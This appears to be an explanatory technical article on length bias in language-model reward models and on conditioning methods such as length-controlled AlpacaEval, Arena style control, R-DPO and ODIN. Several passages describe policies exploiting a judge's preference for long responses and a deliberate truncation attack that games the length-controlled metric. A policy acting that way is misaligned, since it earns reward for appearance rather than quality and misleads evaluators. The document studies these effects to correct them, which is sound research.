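# Conditioning reward models on response attributes such as length

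## Reward models, length bias and what conditioning means

A reward model, usually a fine-tuned language model, takes a prompt x and a response y and returns a single score, r(x, y), meant to track human preference. Developers of chat assistants use the score to train the assistant, to pick the best of several drafts, and to compare one system with another. They fit the reward model to preference pairs, each made up of two responses to the same prompt and a label for the one an annotator preferred. Annotators pick the longer response somewhat more often than the shorter one, and the fitted model often ends up scoring longer responses higher even when they are no better. Researchers call this length bias, and an assistant trained on a biased score learns to write longer responses.

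Conditioning on length is one family of remedies, in which preference is judged with length held fixed, adjusted for, or stated in the input, so that word count no longer serves as a proxy for quality. The same methods can be applied to any response-level attribute, meaning any measurable property of a whole response, such as its use of lists. Length has received most of the attention because it is easy to count and length bias is very common.

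### From preference pairs to a score

Reward models are used in a training procedure called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes its usual three phases. Developers first fine-tune a pretrained language model on good demonstrations. They then sample pairs of responses from it, collect human preferences between the responses, and fit a reward model to those preferences. Finally, they use the reward model to train the language model further. The preferred response in a pair is called the chosen response, y_c, and the other is called the rejected response, y_r. The reward model often starts as a copy of the fine-tuned language model, with one extra linear layer that outputs a number.

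The link between scores and labels is the Bradley-Terry model, a rule for paired comparisons that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It makes the probability of a preference the sigmoid of the difference between two scores:

P(y_c ≻ y_r | x) = σ(r(x, y_c) − r(x, y_r)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Training maximises the likelihood of the observed labels, which is the same as minimising the loss

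L(r) = −E[log σ(r(x, y_c) − r(x, y_r))]

with the average running over the preference pairs. If the chosen response scores 2 and the rejected one scores 1, the model gives the label a probability of σ(1) ≈ 0.73 and the pair contributes a loss of 0.31. With the scores the other way round the probability is 0.27 and the loss 1.31, and training pushes the two scores apart in the right direction.

Only the difference counts. Take any function f of the prompt alone and define a new score r′(x, y) = r(x, y) + f(x). Then

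r′(x, y_c) − r′(x, y_r) = r(x, y_c) + f(x) − r(x, y_r) − f(x) = r(x, y_c) − r(x, y_r)

and every probability and every loss stays as it was. Scores of 102 and 101 fit the label exactly as well as 2 and 1. Statisticians say that data identify a quantity when the data and the likelihood together determine it uniquely, and in this sense preference pairs do not identify the level of the score for a given prompt. Some developers settle the level by convention, for instance by shifting the scores so that they average zero. Whether one response fits prompt A better than prompt B is a question on which the ordinary loss is silent.

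A length bonus does not cancel in this way, because length is a property of the response. Suppose the score is a quality part plus a fixed bonus for each word, r(x, y) = q(x, y) + a·|y|, where |y| is the number of words. The difference within a pair is then q(x, y_c) − q(x, y_r) + a(|y_c| − |y_r|). If longer responses win more often than the quality part can account for, a positive value of a raises the likelihood, so training will make a positive.

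### From the score to a trained language model

In the third phase the language model becomes a policy, π(y|x), a probability distribution over responses. Developers look for the policy that maximises

E[r(x, y)] − β·KL(π(·|x) ‖ π_ref(·|x))

where y comes from π. The reference policy π_ref is the language model as it stood before preference training. The Kullback-Leibler divergence, KL, measures how far the new policy has moved from it, and β sets the price of moving. The penalty keeps the policy in the region where the reward model is accurate and stops it from collapsing onto a few high-scoring answers. The standard algorithm is proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which samples responses, scores them, and shifts probability towards those that score well.

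Direct preference optimisation, or DPO, reaches the same optimum without a separate reward model. For a fixed prompt, define

p(y|x) = π_ref(y|x)·exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x), with Z(x) = Σ_y π_ref(y|x)·exp(r(x, y)/β)

The sum Z(x), called the partition function, runs over all possible responses and makes the probabilities add up to one. Substituting p into the objective turns it into

β log Z(x) − β·KL(π ‖ p)

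The policy appears only in the second term, and that term is at its best, zero, when π equals p. So p is the optimal policy. Taking logarithms of its definition and solving for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) + β log Z(x)

where π now stands for the optimal policy. Computing Z(x) would mean summing over every text the model could write. Rafailov and colleagues avoid the sum by putting this expression into the Bradley-Terry probability, where both responses answer the same prompt and β log Z(x) cancels like any other function of the prompt. The remaining loss contains only policies:

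L_DPO(π) = −E[log σ(β log(π(y_c|x)/π_ref(y_c|x)) − β log(π(y_r|x)/π_ref(y_r|x)))]

The β log Z(x) terms cancel because both responses share the prompt x. If the responses came from different prompts x and x′, the difference β log Z(x) − β log Z(x′) would remain.

Suppose a prompt has only two possible responses, a short one with reward 0 and a long one with reward 1, and the reference policy gives them probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2. With β = 1, Z(x) = 0.8 + 0.2e ≈ 1.34, and the optimal policy produces the long response about 40% of the time, double the original rate. With β = 0.1, it does so more than 99.9% of the time. If the reward gap is due entirely to length, so is this shift. DPO does not prevent it, because it fits the same likelihood to the same pairs.

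### Evidence of length bias

In *A Long Way to Go*, an early study of the problem, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) trained reward models and then policies on three preference datasets, starting from Llama-7B models. WebGPT has human labels on long answers to open questions. Stack takes its labels from upvotes on technical questions. RLCD has synthetic dialogue pairs, in which one response came from a prompt designed to produce a worse answer.

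| Measurement by Singhal and colleagues | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of always picking the longer response | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| Correlation between reward and length | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Mean tokens per response, before and after PPO | 100, 230 | 203, 257 | 59, 94 |
| Share of the reward gain left at similar length | 2.0% | 53.4% | 27.2% |
| Win rate over the starting model, learned reward | 58% | 58% | 63% |
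| Win rate over the starting model, length-only reward | 56% | 59% | 64% |

WebGPT is the extreme case. Its labels favour the longer response only slightly, yet the reward correlates closely with length. To measure how much PPO improved reward beyond the effect of longer responses, the researchers grouped responses into 20-token length buckets and measured the gain within each bucket, which was almost zero on WebGPT. They also replaced the learned reward with a formula based only on length, which peaks at a target length, and the resulting policies won about as often as those trained on the learned reward.

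The judges in that last comparison were language models simulating human annotators, and they may themselves be biased towards longer answers, but that bias can't fully explain the result. On WebGPT, the length-only policy averaged 118 tokens and won 56% of comparisons, while taking the longest of eight samples gave 141 tokens and won 48%. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the KL penalty stops the policy from simply padding its answers and so pushes it towards more descriptive ones.

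Rebalancing the data did not reliably remove the length bias. When they discarded pairs until longer and shorter responses won equally often at every length gap, the correlation on WebGPT fell to −0.13, but accuracy also fell, from 61.5% to 52.6%. On RLCD the correlation stayed at 0.62. This may be because, as their analysis of training found, the reward models were unsure about most pairs, and their confident predictions, right or wrong, tended to follow length. *Loose lips sink ships* (2023) also reported a strong correlation between score and length across 4,000 outputs, for a reward model trained on Anthropic's "helpful and harmless" dialogue data.

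Cai, Zhu and colleagues (2025) test for length bias more directly in *Disentangling Length Bias in Preference Learning via Response-Conditioned Modeling*. They took the first turns of English conversations from OpenAssistant, a public collection in which volunteers ranked the responses, and labelled the top-ranked response as chosen and the next as rejected. They trained six reward models on most of the data and held out a tenth for testing. The chosen response was longer in 59.78% of the held-out pairs, so always picking the longer response would give about 60% accuracy. Three of the six reward models did worse than that, and the best reached 63.86%.

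In one test, the researchers replaced every prompt with the words "empty prompt"; in another, they gave each pair of responses a prompt drawn at random from elsewhere in the data. The accuracy of a model that judged how well a response answers its prompt should fall to about chance, but accuracy hardly changed. Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, a small open model, scored 62.77% with the true prompts, 65.22% with the emptied ones and 60.87% with the swapped ones. Across the six models, between 85% and 92% of individual verdicts were the same as with the true prompt. These results show that the score depends mostly on the response, but not that it depends on length, since changing the prompt also leaves the response's fluency and formatting intact.

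The table gives a more specific breakdown, showing accuracy by length gap, which is the number of words in the chosen response minus the number in the rejected one.

| Length gap in words | Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| −100 or less | 9.10% | 18.19% | 18.19% |
| −100 to −50 | 6.06% | 15.16% | 9.10% |
| −50 to 0 | 38.96% | 29.87% | 40.26% |
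| 0 to 50 | 84.40% | 81.65% | 67.89% |
| 50 to 100 | 89.79% | 91.84% | 79.59% |
| 100 or more | 95.52% | 88.46% | 88.06% |

A model that always scored the longer response higher would get 0% in the top half of the table and 100% in the bottom half. Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct comes close to that at both ends. When annotators preferred a response at least 100 words shorter than its rival, it agreed with them about one time in eleven. The published percentages are consistent with a test set of 368 pairs, with roughly 33 in the lowest bucket, so differences between neighbouring cells mean little, but the difference between the two halves is far too large to be chance. Length effects persist in reward models of 2026, although Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) found in *One Bias After Another* that several newer ones penalise verbosity.

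### Is length a confounder?

In the strict sense, a confounder is a common cause of the treatment and the outcome. If older patients take a drug more often and also die more often, age confounds the comparison of the drug with no drug. For preference data, *Causal methods for LLM development and evaluation* (2026) treats the presented pair of responses as the treatment, the recorded preference as the outcome, and the prompt as the context or confounder. Under this assignment, length is a feature of the treatment. It does not cause the response, so it cannot be a confounder in the strict sense, although much of the literature calls it one.

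In many settings, length is better called a mediator, a variable through which the treatment acts. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) study an automatic benchmark in which a GPT-4 judge compares a chatbot's responses with those of a baseline model. The choice of chatbot affects response length, which in turn affects the verdict. They therefore write of "undesirable mediators", though they also use the word "confounder".

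Whether length is called a confounder or a mediator matters in practice. Adjusting for a real confounder removes an error from the estimate, while adjusting for a mediator changes what is estimated, from the total effect of a response to its effect apart from length. Whether that second estimate is useful depends on which effects of the response operate through length.

Length acts like a confounder when the question concerns some other attribute. *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) considers how much a reward model responds to an attribute such as helpfulness. If the helpful responses in the data are also longer, the difference in average reward between helpful and unhelpful responses mixes the effects of helpfulness and length. The causal quantity is the average of R(X, Y(1)) − R(X, Y(0)), where Y(1) and Y(0) are versions of one response that differ only in the attribute. For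 length, this definition requires two versions of a response that differ only in length. Such a pair may not exist, because extra words have to add something, whether information, repetition or filler.

The way people gather the data may also introduce confounders in the strict sense. *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (2025) warns of unobserved confounding when developers rely on whatever prompts users write. For example, a user who wants thoroughness may both ask a certain kind of question and prefer long answers to it. The paper recommends deliberately varying the hidden factors during data collection, because changes to the model's architecture have inherent limits.

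### Three roles of length

Suppose someone asks how to reset a router and gets two correct responses, one of 100 words and one of 200. If the longer response is the shorter one with padding, the two should score the same. If it includes a necessary step that the shorter one leaves out, it should score higher. If the request set a limit of 120 words, it should score lower. The word counts are the same in all three cases, so a correction that uses only those counts can't get all three right.

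According to *Beyond Reward Hacking* (2025), annotators may unconsciously associate longer responses with quality. If length sways raters by itself, conditioning should remove the whole effect, so that two responses with the same content get the same score whatever their length. Fein and colleagues set a narrower requirement that is easier to test. On school mathematics problems, verbosity alone should not make a reward model prefer a wrong answer to a right one.

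Hu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, split the quality of a response into desirability and information mass. Desirability covers matters such as correctness and consistency and does not depend on length. Information mass, which they measure by conditional entropy, grows with the word count. They had GPT-4 write responses in several styles and judge them against its own ordinary responses. Detailed responses beat ordinary ones, and ordinary ones beat concise ones. A response pasted three times over was three times as long but contained no new information, and its win rate fell below 50%.

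The copying test suggests that raw length doesn't win comparisons, at least with GPT-4 as the judge. The test doesn't completely isolate length, since repeating a text three times also makes the writing worse, and Hu and colleagues attribute the drop to damaged consistency. Human raters may also judge differently from GPT-4. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) leaves open whether human preference is independent of length, given that people tend to rate thorough explanations above brief, vague ones.

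Where length carries information, conditioning should remove only the length effect that remains once that information is held fixed. Forcing the score to be unrelated to length removes too much. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites tests by Bu and colleagues of two such remedies, one that balances the data by length and one that gives the reward model separate outputs for length and quality. Both weakened the correlation with length, but they also lowered overall accuracy and more than doubled the failure rate on prompts where annotators favour the longer response.

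When a prompt sets a word limit, meeting it is part of answering well, so the score should depend on the response's length relative to that limit. Conditioning here means building in that dependence. A general bias toward longer or shorter responses doesn't help a reward model judge whether a response meets the limit. When Cai and colleagues tested their reward models on pairs of equivalent responses, only one of which met a stated limit, accuracy was close to 50%, which is chance level. Most prompts state no limit, and *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) argues that the expected length is then often ill-defined.

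Preference labels do not record whether raters preferred a longer response for its added information or for its length alone. Suppose quality rises by g points per 100 extra words because of the added information, and raters give another h points per 100 words for length alone. If information always grows in step with length in the data, the labels identify only the sum g + h. Then g = 1 and h = 0 fits the data exactly as well as g = 0 and h = 1, but the first case needs no length correction and the second needs a full one. Distinguishing them requires pairs in which length and information vary separately, or an assumption that separates the two effects. The data also need overlap in length between the systems being compared. *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024) points out that if a system's responses are always longer than the baseline's, nobody can accurately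 estimate how good they would be at the baseline's length.

### Ways of conditioning

Methods differ in where they account for length. Dubois and colleagues add a length term to the likelihood and set it to zero when they compute the final win rate. *Post-hoc Reward Calibration* (2024) leaves the trained reward model unchanged, estimates from a batch of scored responses how much of the score is due to length, and removes that part. Hu and colleagues compare each response with one from the same length interval. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* states a length limit in the prompt, so that a response can be judged on whether it meets the limit. Cai and colleagues also use stated limits, but they hold the response fixed and compare two prompts, training the model to score whether the response better fits the plain request or the same request plus a word limit.

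## Length as a term in the pairwise likelihood: length-controlled evaluation and R-DPO

The most direct way to condition a preference judgement on length is to give length its own coefficient in the Bradley-Terry probability. This standard statistical adjustment works well for ranking finished chatbots, where each chatbot's quality is a single number. It fails for reward models, because a network that reads the whole response can reproduce the length term by itself. R-DPO, a length-regularised variant of DPO, keeps the term, but the developer has to choose the coefficient.

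### Length-controlled AlpacaEval

AlpacaEval has 805 instructions, chosen to resemble what users ask a chatbot. GPT-4 Turbo serves as both baseline and judge, and the win rate is the average probability the judge assigns to the tested chatbot's response being better than the baseline's. The benchmark's designers randomised the order of the two responses but did not adjust for length, since human annotators had shown similar biases. Once AlpacaEval became a public leaderboard, developers could raise their models' rankings by making responses longer. Dubois and colleagues measured the effect of verbosity by changing the baseline model's prompt. The model's win rate against its ordinary responses, 50% by definition, fell to 22.9% when they asked for concise responses and rose to 64.3% when they asked for as much detail as possible.

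Their remedy is a logistic regression fitted to the judge's verdicts. For a tested model m, a baseline b and an instruction x, with responses y_m and y_b, it has three terms:

P(y_m ≻ y_b | x) = σ((θ_m − θ_b) + φ_m·tanh((|y_m| − |y_b|)/s) + (ψ_m − ψ_b)·γ_x)

The first term is the difference in strength between the two models. The second is the length term, in which s is the standard deviation of the length gap and φ_m measures how much the verdicts for the evaluated model depend on length. The tanh function makes extra length count for progressively less, so a gap of one standard deviation gives 0.76 and a gap of two gives 0.96. In the third term, γ_x is the difficulty of the instruction for the baseline, which may be much better at coding than at other tasks. This term accounts for variation between instructions, which makes the other estimates more precise. It doesn't correct a bias, because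 the difficulty doesn't depend on which model is being evaluated.

Dubois and colleagues then drop the length term and average what remains:

length-controlled win rate = 100 · E_x[σ((θ_m − θ_b) + (ψ_m − ψ_b)·γ_x)]

Dropping the term is the same as setting the length gap to zero. The resulting win rate estimates the direct effect of the choice of chatbot, with length as the mediator, which is how often the judge would prefer this chatbot if its responses were as long as the baseline's. A zero gap, unlike any other fixed gap, favors neither model, so a model compared with itself still scores exactly 50%, and swapping the two models turns a win rate of 30% into one of 70%.

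Suppose a tested chatbot has θ_m − θ_b = −0.4, φ_m = 1.2 and ψ_m − ψ_b = 0.5, and s is 100 words. On an instruction with γ_x = 0.6, its response is 100 words longer than the baseline's. The three terms are −0.4, 0.91 and 0.3, which sum to 0.81 and give a win probability of 69%. Without the length term, the sum is −0.1 and the probability is 47.5%. On another instruction, with γ_x = −0.6 and a response 50 words longer than the baseline's, the probability is 46% with the length term and 33% without it. Averaged over the two instructions, the chatbot's win rate is 58% before the correction and 40% after it.

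Dubois and colleagues first estimate the difficulties γ_x from all the models together. They then estimate the remaining coefficients for each model separately, so that adding a model to the leaderboard doesn't change the published scores of older ones.

### What the correction changed

With length controlled, the baseline's win rate ranged only from 41.9% under the concise instruction to 51.6% under the detailed one. Claude 3 Opus rose from 29.0% to 40.4%, and the June 2023 version of GPT-4 moved up 20 places. Proprietary models generally benefited because they tended to write shorter responses, while the biggest drops in rank were among open models trained with RLHF. Dubois and colleagues consider this consistent with the open models having exploited the judge's length bias.

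They also compared the leaderboard with Chatbot Arena, a website where users put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better response. Across 38 models, the length correction raised the rank correlation with the Arena from 0.94 to 0.98. The bootstrap p-value for the improvement was 0.07, so chance could plausibly explain it. The higher correlation suggests that the GPT-4 judge gave length more weight than human voters did. But Arena voters may favour long responses too, so it does not establish that the corrected figure measures quality apart from length.

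The researchers tested two simpler corrections that others had proposed. A length-normalised win rate divides the raw win rate by a function of the average length difference. A length-balanced win rate gives equal total weight to the instructions where the tested model wrote more than the baseline and to those where it wrote less.

| Metric | Correlation with the Arena | Variation across verbosity instructions | Points gained by truncation |
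|---|---|---|---|
| Raw win rate | 0.94 | 26% | 0.0 |
| Length-controlled | 0.98 | 10% | 8.5 |
| Length-normalised | 0.96 | 15% | 3.6 |
| Length-balanced | 0.95 | 15% | 40.8 |

The last column concerns a deliberate attack on the metric. A developer cuts almost every response to a few characters, sparing only those that clearly beat the baseline at about the same length. Nearly all the losses then come from very short responses, so the regression attributes them to length and predicts a good result at equal length. With GPT-4's responses, this attack produced a raw win rate of 3.7% but a length-controlled win rate of 25.9%. Dubois and colleagues therefore added a weak penalty on φ_m, which makes the regression attribute poor results to the model's strength first and to length second. The penalty lowered the length-controlled win rate to 12.2% and had almost no effect on honest entries. When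 quality and length are so closely correlated in the data, the penalty largely determines how much of the result the regression attributes to each.

Later work on preference training has adopted the metric. For example, *Debiasing Online Preference Learning via Preference Feature Preservation* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) reports its main gains as length-controlled win rates.

### Style control in Chatbot Arena

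The Arena's own ranking comes from a Bradley-Terry model with one strength per chatbot, fitted to users' votes. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024), a post from the group that ran the site, describes how its researchers added style to that model:

P(A wins) = σ(θ_A − θ_B + Σ_k δ_k·z_k)

Each z_k is the normalised difference between the two responses in the number of tokens, Markdown headers, bold passages or lists. The researchers divide the difference by the sum of the two values before normalising it. Responses of 500 and 520 tokens therefore give about 0.02, while responses of 20 and 40 tokens give 0.33, although both pairs differ by 20 tokens. The researchers fit the strengths and the style coefficients together and publish the strengths as the style-controlled ranking.

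| Features in the regression | Length | Lists | Headers | Bold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length and Markdown | 0.249 | 0.031 | 0.024 | 0.019 |
| Markdown only | – | 0.111 | 0.044 | 0.056 |
| Length only | 0.267 | – | – | – |

Length has by far the largest effect. For two models of equal strength, a one-unit increase in the normalised length feature raises the win probability from 50% to 56%. Adding length to the regression lowers the coefficient for lists from 0.111 to 0.031, so most of the apparent preference for lists came from their association with longer responses. Adding the Markdown features hardly changes the length coefficient.

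Controlling for all four features moved GPT-4o mini from 6th to 11th place and Grok-2 mini from 6th to 18th, while Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th. LMSYS acknowledges that the analysis is observational. A model that works through a problem step by step may write a response that is both longer and better, and the regression then attributes some of the improvement to length. Randomised trials could separate the effects of length and quality, and LMSYS planned to run some.

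Developers have since extended this kind of regression to other features. *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* (Chen, Chiang and Li, 2025) adds the response's sentiment and number of emojis. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* (2025) describes a rival leaderboard that also controls for loading time. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, the site added two terms in May 2026 for a new type of vote, collected when it turns an ordinary chat into a comparison. One term accounts for an advantage for the model shown on the left, and the other for an advantage for models from the same organisation as the one that wrote the earlier turns. Position is easier to correct for than length because being on the left doesn't make a response better, so the correction can safely remove the whole effect.

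### Testing a finished reward model at equal length

A similar regression can check whether length explains a reward model's verdicts. Ghazaryan and Dönmez (2026), in *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased*, tested 27 reward models on safety, ethics and social stereotypes, and studied five of them closely. In some of their material, the two texts in a pair differ systematically in length. For each of the five models, they regressed the outcome of each comparison on the difference in token count:

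log(P/(1 − P)) = β₀ + β₁·Δ

Here P is the probability that the reward model scores the first text higher, and Δ is the first text's token count minus the second's. When the texts have equal length, Δ is zero, so the adjusted result depends only on β₀. When the first text is correct, σ(β₀) is the model's accuracy at equal length.

One task in the ETHICS dataset is to choose the more pleasant of two situations. All five reward models tended to favour the longer description, with β₁ between 0.07 and 0.14 per token. For InternLM2-7B, the coefficient was 0.122 and the accuracy at equal length was 56.5%. Under the fitted equation, its accuracy would be about 70% on pairs where the correct description is five tokens longer and 41% where it is five tokens shorter. The two kinds of pair are nearly balanced in the dataset, so the overall accuracy of 54.4% was close to the equal-length figure. Adjusting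 for length changed accuracy by no more than three percentage points for any of the five models, so length bias didn't explain why accuracy was so close to chance. The wording of the prompt had a much larger effect. When the researchers asked for a pleasant situation instead of posing a fixed question, accuracy rose to between 69% and 79%.

The other main check used StereoSet, a collection of sentences with stereotypical, anti-stereotypical and unrelated continuations. The unrelated continuations averaged 6.6 words and the stereotypical ones 8.4, so a preference for length could have looked like a preference for stereotypes. Adjusting for length changed the scores, which are log-odds, by at most 0.11. Ghazaryan and Dönmez also replaced the unrelated continuations with others of matching length, and no model's preference changed direction. The replacement test doesn't assume that log-odds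 change linearly with length, so its agreement with the adjustment makes the result more convincing.

The regression could not isolate the effect of length in WinoGender, a dataset of sentences that differ only in a pronoun, because swapping the pronoun changes length by a constant. If Δ has the same value d in every pair, the outcomes determine only the sum β₀ + β₁·d, so more pairs of the same kind would not help estimate β₀ and β₁ separately.

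### Why a reward model cannot learn its own length correction

Suppose a developer tries the same correction while training a reward model. The score is

r(x, y) = q(x, y) + b·|y|

where q is a neural network that reads the prompt and the response, and b is a length coefficient that training adjusts at the same time. The plan is to discard b·|y| at the end and keep q as a measure of quality. But for any number c, the developer could equally have

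q′(x, y) = q(x, y) + c·|y| and b′ = b − c

which gives

q′(x, y) + b′·|y| = q(x, y) + c·|y| + (b − c)·|y| = q(x, y) + b·|y|

The scores, the preference probabilities and the loss are all unchanged. The likelihood depends only on the sum, so the data do not identify b.

For example, suppose the chosen response has 200 words and the rejected one has 100. The following three fits all give a total score difference of 1.5.

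| Fit | Difference in q | Length coefficient b | Probability with the length term | Probability from q alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.5 | 0.01 | 82% | 62% |
| c = 0.01 | 1.5 | 0 | 82% | 82% |
| c = −0.01 | −0.5 | 0.02 | 82% | 38% |

All three fit the annotator's label equally well, but once the developer discards the length term, the first two score the chosen response higher and the third scores the rejected one higher.

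AlpacaEval avoids this problem because its quality term is simple. The strength θ_m is one number for all 805 instructions, so it cannot reproduce a length gap that varies from one instruction to the next. The difficulties γ_x can't reproduce it either, because all the models share them. If the regression had a free quality parameter for every combination of model and instruction, that parameter could absorb the length term just as q does.

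Pairs in which information and length vary separately can't identify b either, because the substitution works for any set of pairs. A training run will still end with some value of b, but that value depends on choices such as the starting point, the learning rates and any penalty on the weights. To give b a definite meaning, the developer has to restrict q, for instance by requiring it to be uncorrelated with length.

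### R-DPO

Park, Rafailov and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, set a price for length instead of estimating its effect. They start from the objective that underlies DPO and subtract α for each token of the response:

E[r(x, y) − α·|y|] − β·KL(π(·|x) ‖ π_ref(·|x))

The reward r is still the one behind the annotators' choices, including any preference they have for length. The derivation of DPO goes through as before, with r(x, y) − α·|y| in place of r(x, y), and solving for r gives

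r(x, y) = β log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) + β log Z(x) + α·|y|

In the Bradley-Terry probability, the β log Z(x) terms again cancel, but the length terms remain:

L_R-DPO(π) = −E[log σ(β log(π(y_c|x)/π_ref(y_c|x)) − β log(π(y_r|x)/π_ref(y_r|x)) + α(|y_c| − |y_r|))]

The α term penalizes long responses, even though it has a plus sign. When the chosen response is longer, the term already accounts for part of the annotator's preference, so the policy has less to learn from the pair. When the chosen response is shorter, the term is negative and the policy has to move further to fit the label.

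Let m stand for the two policy terms in the loss. The gradient pushes m upwards for each pair with weight σ(−(m + α(|y_c| − |y_r|))). At the start of training, the policy equals the reference policy and m is zero, so in ordinary DPO every pair has a weight of 0.5. With α = 0.01, the weight is 0.27 if the chosen response is 100 tokens longer than the rejected one and 0.73 if it is 100 tokens shorter. The policy therefore initially learns almost three times as fast from the second pair as from the first.

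The choice of α also affects where training ends up. Suppose two particular responses differ by 100 tokens and annotators prefer the longer one 70% of the time. With the longer response in the chosen position, the likelihood is highest when the whole expression inside the sigmoid equals log(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. In ordinary DPO, that expression is just m, so m is 0.85. With α = 0.005, the length term adds 0.5 and m falls to 0.35. With α = 0.01, the length term adds 1 and m is −0.15, so the policy moves slightly towards the shorter response even though most annotators preferred the longer one.

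The preference data can't determine which of these values is right. If π₀ is the policy that minimises the ordinary DPO loss, then a policy proportional to π₀(y|x)·exp(−α·|y|/β) achieves the same loss under R-DPO. This is the earlier substitution, with the policy's log-ratio in place of q. A sufficiently flexible policy can fit the labels equally well for any α, so training α along with the policy would not identify it. The developer must set it by hand, using an outside criterion such as the length of the resulting responses or a judge's verdict. R-DPO also applies the same penalty to every token, so it penalises a necessary instruction as much as padding of the same length.

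Park and colleagues used quite different values of α in different experiments. For Reddit TL;DR, a dataset of summaries of Reddit posts, they set α to 0.05 when comparing response lengths, but to 0.2 and 0.5 when comparing quality. For Anthropic's helpful and harmless dialogues, they used values from 0.005 to 0.1.

### The original R-DPO experiments

These experiments used the same two datasets and Pythia 2.8B, a small language model from 2023. Chosen responses were on average about 5% longer than rejected ones in the dialogues and 8% longer in the summaries. Despite these small differences, ordinary DPO produced responses about twice as long on average as those in the data. Smaller values of β led to longer responses. With the length penalty, responses stayed much closer in length to those the model produced before preference training.

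To measure quality, the researchers had GPT-4 compare 256 sampled responses with the chosen responses in each dataset. At the same β, the penalty slightly raised the win rate on dialogue and slightly lowered it on summaries, but neither change was statistically significant. When they compared policies with similar response lengths, however, the penalty helped. A penalised policy with a small β wrote responses about as long as those of an ordinary DPO policy with β = 0.5, but its win rate was higher by close to 20% on dialogue and 15% on summaries. The low β let the policy change more during training, while the penalty limited how much longer its responses became. GPT-4 tends to favour long responses, but this bias probably did not produce the gains because the lengths were similar.

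A longer run on the dialogue data suggests why ordinary DPO often stops improving early. Within the first tenth of an epoch (a full pass through the data), its responses became almost twice as long as the starting model's, and its win rate peaked. Length and KL divergence then kept growing, but the win rate did not improve further. With α = 0.1, the win rate rose steadily over two epochs and ended higher than ordinary DPO's, with responses almost half as long and less than 40% of the KL divergence. Park and colleagues suggest that ordinary DPO first exploits the judge's preference for longer responses and then fails to learn subtler features of quality.

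These results come from one small model and two datasets, and the method addresses only attributes that a developer can express as a penalty. Later in 2024, *Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization* proposed changing how DPO computes the likelihood of long responses, and reported 10–40% shorter output and better performance. R-DPO also became a baseline for Rc-DPO, the DPO version of Cai and colleagues' method.

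The R-DPO experiments also showed that a common check for length bias, which uses held-out preference pairs, can miss it. DPO's implicit reward is β log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)). On the dataset's own responses, this reward had little or no correlation with length, and under a strong penalty the correlation was negative. On responses the trained policies had written, length explained 30% to 46% of the variance in reward, even for the policies trained with the penalty. The bias appeared only in the longer responses that training had led the policies to write.

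## Estimating the part of the reward due to length and removing it

In R-DPO, the developer chooses the penalty per token, because the preference labels cannot determine it. Four other methods estimate the effect of length from scores or labels and then remove it, so they need an assumption about quality that the labels do not supply. ODIN, post-hoc calibration and FiMi-RM all assume, in slightly different forms, that quality and length are unrelated on average. ALBM drops that assumption and makes the weight given to length depend on the prompt.

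### ODIN

In *ODIN* (2024), Chen, Zhu and colleagues gave the reward model's final linear layer two outputs, or heads, one for quality (r_Q) and one for length (r_L). During training the reward is the sum of the two, and the ranking loss is otherwise the usual one:

L_rank = −E[log σ(r_Q(x, y_c) + r_L(x, y_c) − r_Q(x, y_r) − r_L(x, y_r))]

On its own, this loss can't tell the heads apart, for the same reason that it can't identify a length coefficient. A second loss settles the division:

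L_length = |ρ(r_Q, |y|)| − ρ(r_L, |y|)

Here ρ is the Pearson correlation across a batch of responses, which measures how closely two quantities follow a straight line. The loss reaches its minimum of −1 when the quality score is uncorrelated with length and the length score is perfectly correlated with it. After training, the developer discards the length head and uses only r_Q for reinforcement learning.

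The second loss works because it restricts the quality score. Moving c·|y| from the length head to the quality head leaves the ranking loss unchanged, but the covariance between the quality score and length becomes

Cov(r_Q, |y|) + c·Var(|y|)

which is zero for only one value of c. If that covariance starts at 50 and lengths have a standard deviation of 100 tokens, then c = −50/100² = −0.005, and the quality head gives up half a point per 100 tokens. The penalty therefore selects one of the many equally good fits. It does so by a convention, which is that anything rising in a straight line with length belongs to the length head, whether it comes from a bias in the raters or from useful information.

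A third loss, |W_Q·W_L|, pushes the weight vectors of the two heads towards being perpendicular, so that the heads use different features. Setting W_Q to zero would trivially minimise this loss, so Chen, Zhu and colleagues normalise the weights to prevent this.

They trained the reward model from Vicuna-7B, an open chat model, on 22,065 comparisons from OpenAssistant. The correlation in the table is Kendall's τ, which compares responses two at a time. It ranges from −1, when the longer response always scores lower, to 1, when the longer one always scores higher.

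| Reward model | Kendall correlation with length | Accuracy, all pairs | Accuracy, chosen longer | Accuracy, rejected longer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.422 | 70.1% | 86.8% | 39.3% |
| Length loss only | −0.04 | 70.1% | 83.3% | 44.8% |
| Length and orthogonality losses | 0.008 | 69.2% | 82.4% | 45.4% |

The correlation fell almost to zero, and accuracy dropped by one point. The two right-hand columns changed much less. The full model was still right almost twice as often when the longer response was better as when the shorter one was.

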